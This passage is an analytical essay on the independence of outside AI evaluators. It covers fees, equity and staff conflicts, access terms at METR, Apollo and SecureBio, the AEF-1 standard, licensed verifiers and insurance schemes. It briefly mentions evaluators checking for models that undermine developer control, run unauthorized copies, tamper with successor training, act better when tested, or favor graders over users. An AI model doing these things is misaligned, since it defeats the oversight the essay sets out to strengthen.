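Banning developers from paying their testers would therefore leave much of the problem in place if developers still chose them. Taking that choice away from developers would do more, even if they still paid. Some bias might remain, because people may favor whoever pays them even when their contract is safe, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments on auditors' pay. A developer that cannot replace its tester can still make the work harder by answering questions slowly or interpreting the access agreement narrowly.

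### Equity and the Goodfire case

Testers can have financial ties to AI developers other than fees. In April 2025 Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In Goodfire's announcement, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls research into the inner workings of models "among the best bets" for making them understandable.

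Menlo Ventures, which led the round, reports in *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that Goodfire was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had earlier received money from a fund that Menlo runs jointly with Anthropic.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) cites Anthropic's investment in Goodfire as an example of a rival's stake in a tester. He notes that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the shares. A small stake without a board seat would give Anthropic little influence over what Goodfire reports about OpenAI.

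It is also hard to say which way such a stake would bias Goodfire's findings. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, but as a shareholder it would also benefit if Goodfire kept a large customer happy. Anthropic's own definition of independence requires only that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, so it would not cover a case where a rival of that company has invested in the evaluator.

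Medicine has stricter rules on this point. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, the same rule would let Goodfire contribute its analysis but leave any verdict on OpenAI's models to others.

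Mowshowitz cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale at that price would be worth far more than any testing fee, so a firm hoping to sell itself to a client would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners were not mainly seeking such a sale.

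These ties matter less for Goodfire's current work because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults in training and would be worse off with a flattering report. The ties would matter much more if OpenAI publicly cited Goodfire's findings as independent proof that a model was safe.

### Products sold alongside testing

Goodfire also sells software for examining the inside of models, and OpenAI says Goodfire will use it in the assessment. The assessment therefore also demonstrates the software to OpenAI, a possible buyer. If the software performs well, Goodfire can tell other customers about it.

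Apollo Research has a similar mix of business. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appeared on a website that invites visitors to try Watcher, the company's monitoring tool. Part of the pilot examines whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect an attempt to undermine its developers' control, which is close to the problem a monitoring product is meant to solve.

A tester that sells monitoring tools has some reason to find that models need more monitoring. That would push it to overstate risks, the opposite of the leniency Weil predicts. But if the developer might also buy the tools, the tester has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. The two pressures need not cancel out, since a report could exaggerate the dangers the tools address and understate others.

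A tester's business interests can also affect its views on regulation. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an online forum, argues that evaluation organizations' incentives sometimes lead them to join AI companies in fighting rules that would force companies to act on worrying results. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would presumably bring existing testers more work, because it would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

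### Shared donors

A tester that refuses developers' money needs other funders, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that funding for outside evaluations is concentrated in a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Bak-Coleman traces some of that money to billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support organizations evaluating those companies. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

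Bak-Coleman borrows his test of independence from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff are asked to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict, and then to consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment." Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply this test to an oil company's environmental auditor. They would probably not trust the auditor if its funding came from a charity set up by the company's investors, even if the charity were legally separate.

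METR wrote the test for conflicts among the staff who work on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman applies it to the funding of a whole field. The extension is reasonable, but his diagrams show only who gave money to whom and who worked where, not whether a donor influenced any finding. He acknowledges that the diagrams are incomplete. He also says explicitly that public trust is at issue as well as actual influence, and his evidence is much stronger on trust.

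It is again unclear which way any influence would push. A donor who owns shares in an AI company would lose money if a report damaged it. But people who donate to AI safety groups mostly do so because they think AI is dangerous, and they may be more willing to fund testers who agree. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and Bak-Coleman expects people to raise this in reply. Moving the shares removes the chance of personal profit, though the charity still has more to give away if they rise.

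Testers with the same funder may also share blind spots, even if the funder never interferes, because it may have chosen them all for an approach it liked. If three such testers reach the same conclusion, readers may count it as three separate opinions. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks developers to include several organizations with different viewpoints and let them report where they disagree, but organizations with the same funders may disagree less often than their number suggests.

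### Staff who move between developers and testers

Some of the ties are personal. Bak-Coleman counts Guidelight among the supposedly independent groups. Its chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him with work on a risk report that covered OpenAI. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

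During METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, as Bak-Coleman found in METR's own disclosures. Like a contract renewal for a testing firm, a job offer is a future benefit that the developer can grant or withhold after seeing the evaluator's work. METR's refusal of developers' fees does not remove this incentive, because the benefit would go to the employee.

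A past job is harder to interpret, because former employees may still have friends at the company or may have left because they distrusted it. Scientific journals usually ask authors to disclose such ties for several years afterward. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The protocols in OpenAI's embedded program also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods."

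Family ties have also drawn criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the objection to this investigation, but the tie would be relevant if the same investigator later helped assess OpenAI.

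AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging models. In March, METR found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring that it thought was very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems, which supports their view. These former employees would also be hard to replace. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills for the auditing that some lawmakers want. A Massachusetts bill would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months.

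Banning former employees would therefore leave testers with fewer people who know where to look for problems. Banning people from negotiating for a job with a company while they assess it would do much less harm, because it would affect few people at any one time, and it would remove the more direct temptation.

### How far the replies succeed

Having several clients protects a tester, as contract research organizations have long argued. In the invented example, the tester would need nine clients to have more than $80 million at stake, assuming each was worth $9 million in future work and all would leave if a softened report were exposed. Few companies build the most capable models, so a specialist in testing them would struggle to find nine. Developers also talk to each other and read published reports, so a tester that is hard on one may find the others more reluctant to hire it.

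Professional norms make testers less likely to give in to pressure. Many testers chose the work because they worry about dangerous AI, and they would be ashamed to hide a danger. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds rules that others can check, including that developers should not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them. But the developer can still hire someone else, and norms are better at preventing an outright lie than a long series of close judgments that all favor the client.

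Even if a tester refuses fees, the developer still decides what access it gets. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for their pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI can also refuse Transluce's requests for access, but Transluce has editorial control and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Developers have invited testers back after unwelcome findings, which is the best evidence against the critics. Anthropic gave METR much wider access seven months after METR exposed the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor after METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Apollo's earlier joint work with OpenAI found that, as training proceeds, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over users' instructions. OpenAI then gave Apollo a four-month assignment inside the company.

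These cases make it hard to believe that developers routinely drop critical testers, and a renewal rate of 50% after a critical report may well be too low. But outsiders hear mostly about published reports and the testers that developers kept. A tester that quietly lost its access, or toned down a draft to keep it, would leave little trace. The known findings were also mostly about problems that developers could fix at modest cost, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat a tester whose report threatened a profitable release.

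## The case that access and contract terms matter more than payment

Many working testers worry less about who pays them than about how much they can see and publish. They think a tester that takes no fee but has little access to a model will learn little about it. They place more trust in a tester that has deep access, controls its own report and openly declares its conflicts of interest, even if the developer covers its costs.

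The public hears about a danger only if a tester finds it and reports it. In a hypothetical case, an unpaid tester working through an API would find a certain flaw 20% of the time and always report it. An embedded evaluator would find it 70% of the time but, under pressure from the developer, report it in only 80% of those cases. The public would then hear about the flaw 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8) from the embedded evaluator, compared with 20% from the unpaid tester. The embedded evaluator would have to hide more than 71% of its findings before the public heard about the flaw more often from the unpaid tester.

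In the example, finding a flaw and reporting it are separate matters. Critics of embedding doubt this, because working closely with a developer helps an evaluator find flaws but may also make them harder to report. Much therefore depends on whether contract terms can keep embedded evaluators candid.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR accepts no compensation for its model evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk assessments. It does accept model access and free tokens from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The access and tokens are valuable to METR, and a developer could stop supplying them.

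When Adan and colleagues score evaluators' independence, they count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, the donations METR receives protect its independence better than the tokens do.

METR's published evaluations show how much it relies on developers' cooperation. It lists 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If METR refused all help from the developer of a closed model such as Claude, it could test only what ordinary customers can use, and only after release.

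METR has criticized a company that gave it access. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could review the argument. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."

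METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests. It also wrote an updated review to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make, but advised readers to use the original review, in which it judged the report as first received.

An outsider with only the public report would probably have missed the miscounted answer, so the case is good evidence that access matters. It is weaker evidence that fees matter less than access, because METR had access and also took no fee. SecureBio would make a better comparison because it is sometimes paid and sometimes not.

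### SecureBio's rules for paid and unpaid work

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. It discloses in every public report whether it received money, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. Its published principles apply to every assessment, paid or unpaid.

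Several of these rules concern access. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for one without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge some danger, it says so in its public report.

Other rules prevent developers from training a model to pass the test. SecureBio shares some tasks, known as a holdout set, with no outside organization. If a model scored 80% on tasks that the developer could have seen and 50% on comparable holdout tasks, the gap would suggest that the model had learned those particular tasks and not the underlying biology. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, in its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers overall scores instead of results for each task, so they cannot tell which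 tasks to work on.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but have no authority to remove a result for being unfavorable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone build a weapon. Whenever it removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

A holdout set works equally well whoever pays for the test, which supports the view that method and terms can matter more than fees. The publication rules depend more on SecureBio's willingness to enforce them against a company whose next model it hopes to test. These principles are SecureBio's own promises, and they don't show how it behaves in a dispute.

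### Why Apollo wants the access of an employee

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. First, some of the worst accidents could happen inside the company long before release. A model working against its developer might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Second, the danger also depends on how the company handles the model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work.

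An evaluator with an employee's access can compare the model's behavior in tests with records of its real work inside the company, and can ask engineers what they did after an alarm.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building this work around the developer's own safety claims. The evaluator would try to verify or disprove each claim and then report publicly. For instance, a developer might claim that it monitors every AI agent working on its systems. An evaluator could search the developer's records for agents that the monitors missed, much as METR did when it found the faulty setting at Anthropic. A specific claim gives the evaluator something to disprove and makes it harder to write a vague, favorable verdict.

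Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Although a contract can guarantee access, it cannot easily make executives act on the findings.

Anthropic defends embedding evaluators on different grounds. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share. Without them, such information might realistically get no outside review.

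### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a company's systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. The paper bases its idea of auditing on deep, secure access to non-public information.

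According to the security consultancy RockCyber, the paper sets AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. A developer determined to mislead its auditor could therefore probably succeed, whether or not it paid the auditor.

RockCyber advises companies that buy AI products to ask whether the assessor saw non-public information or only the developer's marketing, and not to treat a careful test of one model as an assessment of the whole organization. An embedded evaluator's assessment can also be too narrow if its contract covers a single training run.

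### The conditions in AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for evaluators to complete, on December 4, 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Dave and colleagues list METR, SecureBio and the research organization RAND among the other founding members, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. The testers thus wrote the standard by which others judge them. They know from experience which restrictions ruin a test, but they also have an interest in conditions they can meet.

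Adan and colleagues summarize the standard for access: evaluators must at least be free to send the model any questions they choose, and ideally they can also examine its inner workings. Evaluators also need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to do the job thoroughly. They must control the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of the results.

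AEF-1 requires that the developer has not exercised organizational or financial control over the evaluator. This does not forbid fees, since SecureBio follows AEF-1 and sometimes asks developers to cover its costs. But an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to show that the developer had no financial control over it.

**Contingent payment.** SecureBio lists its refusal of any funding that depends on results among the ways it fulfills the standard.

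The standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. They must also disclose any equity that a competitor of the developer holds in them, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Recusal takes a person with a conflict of interest off the job, whereas disclosure leaves them on it and lets readers decide how much to discount the result. Apollo Research has a rule that anyone with a financial interest in an organization stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it. In a field with few specialists, a team can lose the person who best understands the problem through recusal, but readers don't have to guess how much the conflict mattered.

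Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. They also ask whether evaluators can keep testing as new models come out, and whether they can attack a model without risking their access. An evaluation could meet every condition of AEF-1 even if the developer were free to end the evaluator's access the following week.

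### The open letter's terms for embedding

The researchers who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter in September 2026 wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as the developer's senior risk staff, including the same systems, data, tools and offices, and candid one-on-one conversations with employees. They allowed exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

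They also wanted evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board, so a chief executive who disliked a finding could not keep it from the directors. Evaluators would control their own reports, and nondisclosure agreements would be limited. The developer could remove information only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, privacy or public safety. METR's agreement with Anthropic gave the company a broader right to redact, covering any non-public information.

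The letter's signatories asked that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. A promise of continued funding would help a paid tester, but losing access is the greater risk for an unpaid one such as METR. The letter does not explicitly guarantee that an evaluator can return after a critical report.

The signatories wanted embedding to supplement other checks. They also asked developers to publish more and to give outside researchers more kinds of access. This matters because a team of six inside a company cannot try everything that hundreds of outside researchers might think of.

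### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his first essay on evaluators' ties to industry, people involved in the Forum pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. He replied in December with a second essay, which describes the standard as full of loopholes. It begins with a fable about Andy, who helped start an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to found an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He fears he would lose both the job and his next invitation if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favorable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

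He first objects that the question about employment covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer "no." The checklist for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, did not show Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. The Forum could easily fix this by asking about the previous few years, as medical journals do. The answers would not disqualify anyone, but they would save readers from searching through evaluators' biographies.

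The omission of pending job offers is more serious, since a past salary gives the developer no comparable hold over the report.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar the developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic, or vice versa. The evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's equity. Disclosure is probably enough for a small stake, such as Anthropic's investment in Goodfire may now be, but not for outright control, because a company should not be able to run the organization that judges its rival.

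His objection about future access is the hardest to answer. A standard for a single evaluation can record how the developer behaved during it, but cannot show whether the evaluator softened a sentence in the hope of being invited back. Adding a question about this to the checklist would not help much, since nearly every tester would have to answer that it hoped to return. An advance commitment to a fixed number of assessments would help more.

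Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the policy that many medical journals use takes about one page. The length is a poor reason to reject the standard, since much of it covers access and methods, which a journal's conflict policy does not. But the comparison does show that medical journals routinely ask the questions AEF-1 leaves out.

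### The evaluator who was discussing a job

A METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic during the autumn assessment. According to Bak-Coleman, METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the evaluator did not yet work for Anthropic, but the question did not cover job talks.

METR disclosed the job talks in the same report. AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts would clearly cover such talks, but its specific question does not. A less careful organization could answer the specific question truthfully without mentioning job talks, and its readers would not learn about them.

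Even with disclosure, readers also need to know what the evaluator did on the project, because someone who managed the computing could influence the conclusions much less than someone who wrote them. Taking the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began would have been better than disclosure, even if it meant losing some expertise.

METR's findings do not seem written to please a future employer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same work, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. That was an unwelcome finding for a developer that had just given METR unusually wide access. The conflict of interest may still have affected smaller judgments, and readers have no report from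 a team without the conflict for comparison.

### Access without evidence

Even a fully independent evaluator with broad access may be unable to prove much. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early discussions about working with Anthropic as an evaluator, so she was not arguing against embedding evaluators.

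METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, illustrates her point. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Outsiders could not weigh those interpretations themselves, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

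Readers have to rely much more on the evaluators' judgment when another team can't simply rerun the test. The obvious remedy is to give a second team the same access and have it reach its own conclusions before the two teams discuss their findings. This would cost more and expose more secrets, but it would show whether the conclusion depended on who did the evaluation.

### Evaluators who grow close to the company

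Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may begin to share the staff's assumptions. An evaluator who knows and likes an engineer may accept a harmless explanation for an odd result that a stranger would have investigated. This can happen without any fee or job offer, and a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal it.

In September 2026, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

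These ties existed before METR's team moved into Anthropic's offices, so they do not show that embedding causes closeness. METR's critical reviews in May and November are evidence that its staff can be friendly with people at AI companies and still find fault with their work.

SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have government authority and a bank cannot remove them, but Anthropic can end METR's access, however much of the company it lets METR see.

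Replacing the evaluators every year or so would make friendships less of a problem, but each new team would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. METR's tester needed that kind of knowledge to find the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring. Keeping some experienced evaluators while regularly adding people from other organizations would preserve more of that knowledge, though the developer would still have to agree to give the newcomers access.

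## The case for someone else choosing and paying the tester

Good contract terms can protect what a tester writes, but the developer still decides whether to hire the tester again. Several proposals would have someone else make that decision, pay the tester, or both. Each must specify who picks, pays and can dismiss the tester, and must give the tester a reason to work carefully once pleasing the developer no longer brings in business.

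### A council between drug companies and researchers

In medicine, Sotelo (2006) made a detailed proposal of this kind in *Regulation of Clinical Research Sponsored by Pharmaceutical Companies*. A Collegiate Research Council would stand between drug companies and the researchers who test their drugs. Ten to twelve leading academic institutions would appoint the council, and a regulator such as the FDA would certify it.

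A company with a new drug would send its protocol only to the council. The council would work out what the trial should cost, including the researchers' salaries and its own fee. It would then choose the researchers and offer them the trial without the company's involvement. The researchers would discuss money only with administrators from the council or their own institution. The council would also monitor the random assignment of patients to treatments and analyze the results before publication. The results would become public even if the drug failed.

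Sotelo objected to companies paying researchers directly, because this turned a scientist into something like the company's employee. He did not blame trial design, since companies hire experts to write their protocols. Under his plan, a company's money would still support the trial, but the company could not reward a friendly researcher or drop a critical one.

The council never became a standard part of drug testing. The 2015 survey of German drug companies shows that the direct relationship Sotelo wanted to end was still normal nine years later.

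This may be partly because Sotelo relied on scientific journals to enforce the plan, but a company needs a regulator's approval to sell a drug, not a journal article. Companies could ignore the council unless regulators also rejected trials that had bypassed it. He also wanted the council to know the drug's intended price and have a say in whether the benefit justified that price, which gave companies another reason to resist.

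In US drug regulation, the independent check comes after the trial. A drug company chooses who runs its trial, but the results go to the FDA, a reviewer it cannot choose. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund this review, a precedent that Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. AI developers face no such reviewer before release, so a lenient test is more likely to be the final check on a model.

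### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

A government could also license private firms to do the reviewing, an idea Hadfield and Clark develop in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the safety outcomes, and developers would have to buy oversight from firms it had licensed to secure them. Weil explains that supporters think agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Competing private firms could keep their methods current.

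American lawmakers call these firms independent verification organizations (IVOs). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to use one. It covers companies that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it has not become law.

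Under the bill, an official in the Commerce Department would license an IVO after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to systems and staff, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the official and the developer at the same time. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Under the bill, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

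The developer would still choose its IVO from the licensed firms. The bill's section on IVOs has no rule about their fees or about when a developer may dismiss one, and it leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce official. The bill has stricter rules for a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety policy. It bans contingent payment for that audit, and the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

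Licensed IVOs could therefore compete for clients by being lenient, just as unlicensed testers can. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, answers that the government could revoke a firm's license when its work fails in practice. The bill would require this if models that an IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. IVOs would then have good reason to put every serious doubt in writing.

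But somebody has to discover the failure first, and a lenient assessment of an unlikely disaster may stand for years. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, so the victims of a careless assessment could not sue the IVO. That might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also remove one penalty for bad work.

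The official's power to order extra assessments at any time, including to reproduce earlier findings, may deter dishonest reports more than the threat of losing a license does alone. In the earlier invented example, a critical report cost a tester $4 million in future work, so with a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty had to be above $80 million. If repeat assessments raised that chance to 40%, a penalty above $10 million would be enough ($4 million ÷ 0.4), and losing a license could easily cost that much. A different IVO would need to do the repeat assessment, ideally one picked by the official.

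King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing these risks, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful because tests quickly become outdated. But it also leaves more to each IVO's judgment, and leniency is hardest to prove in judgment calls.

### A common fund for testers

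An industry fund could take the choice of tester away from individual developers without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) models such a fund on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. An inspector could have found the defect, but few boilers had routine checks at the time. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. The system now covers products from cars to medical devices.

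Under one proposal for AI, each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose models into a fund, or between $10 million and $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none assessed the same company for too long. An assessor that wanted more work would have to satisfy the nonprofit, not the developer. Anthropic has said that it would prefer a pooled fund to paying its evaluators directly.

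Contributors might still gain too much influence over the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, to convene the founders and provide the first money. If five developers each paid $30 million and one threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund could lose a fifth of its income, and its managers might start to favor gentler assessors.

Pooling fees gives each developer less influence over the tester than it would have if it hired the tester itself and controlled the whole fee. But pooling does less to counter the interests that developers share. They all benefit from quick tests and a narrow definition of danger, and they could press the fund for both.

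When Meta set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, it tried to limit its own control over the board's funding. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. A separate group of trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. The board still needs regular top-ups to continue, so a trust of this kind delays pressure from the funder but doesn't remove it.

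Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the law require AI developers to pay. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay the board's fees or face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Under a similar fund for AI, a developer could not withhold its contribution because it disliked a report.

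Their design combines this fund with licensing. One body would decide which IVOs were qualified for which kinds of work. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees and assign an IVO to each job. To bid, an IVO would submit a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would compare costs only among technically adequate bids and rotate work where several IVOs qualified. A company could object that an IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

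The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, such as collecting the data or delivering the final assessment. An IVO would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Kalkar and colleagues also propose withholding the findings from the administrator, so it could not reward an IVO for reaching a particular conclusion. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto.

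If a developer withheld evidence, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass a test by hiding the relevant records. Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary fund would have no such power, and a developer could turn away even an excellent tester chosen by the fund.

An IVO's future assignments would depend partly on the licensing body's reviews of its work, so it would want to please the reviewer rather than the developer. This is an improvement if the reviewer can recognize a good test, but an inexpert one might reward tidy paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the institutions in their design do not exist or have no mandate for this work, and that nobody has settled how to certify an AI evaluator. They work in AI evaluation themselves and might gain from a larger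 market for it, but their plan would also stop them from choosing their clients.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil's alternative, compulsory liability insurance, relies on the insurer's fear of losing money. The developer would pay a premium, and the insurer would decide how to check the model, using its own staff or outside testers. The developer could look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would also have to pay if it misjudged the danger.

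Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of insurance and the insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay out an average of $10 million a year, so it might charge $12 million. If a lenient tester has missed a flaw that makes the true chance 3%, the average payout is $30 million. The insurer then loses an average of $18 million a year, which gives it a financial incentive to hire a stricter tester.

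Insurers also benefit from making accidents less likely after they sell a policy. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and monitor how people drive. An AI insurer might likewise require a developer to monitor its agents better before renewing the policy.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to insure. Even if the true chance of a catastrophe were 3% a year, the insurer in this example would have about a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.97^10). A careless insurer could therefore look successful for a decade, and its managers might leave before the first claim.

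A separate problem is that an accident could do more damage than an insurer can pay for. Suppose an accident has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion in damage, which averages $10 million a year. An insurer with only $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own average loss is $500,000 a year, a twentieth of the harm it should be trying to prevent. Weil accepted a version of this point in episode 28 of AXRP (2024), an interview podcast about AI safety, saying that no plausible insurance policy could cover the damages if an accident killed a million people.

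*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to extend the cover. Investors would earn a high yield but lose their money if a specified disaster occurred. The bonds would bring in more capital than one insurer has, and investors would want evidence of safety before buying. They could lose only what they had invested, so the largest disasters would remain underinsured.

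Another proposal, from Trout (2024), would make the government the insurer. Developers of the largest models would have to join a federal program and pay according to the risk they created. A government can cover far larger losses than a company, though Trout notes that it could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. To set the price, officials would have to judge how dangerous each model was, so the program would need good testers of its own.

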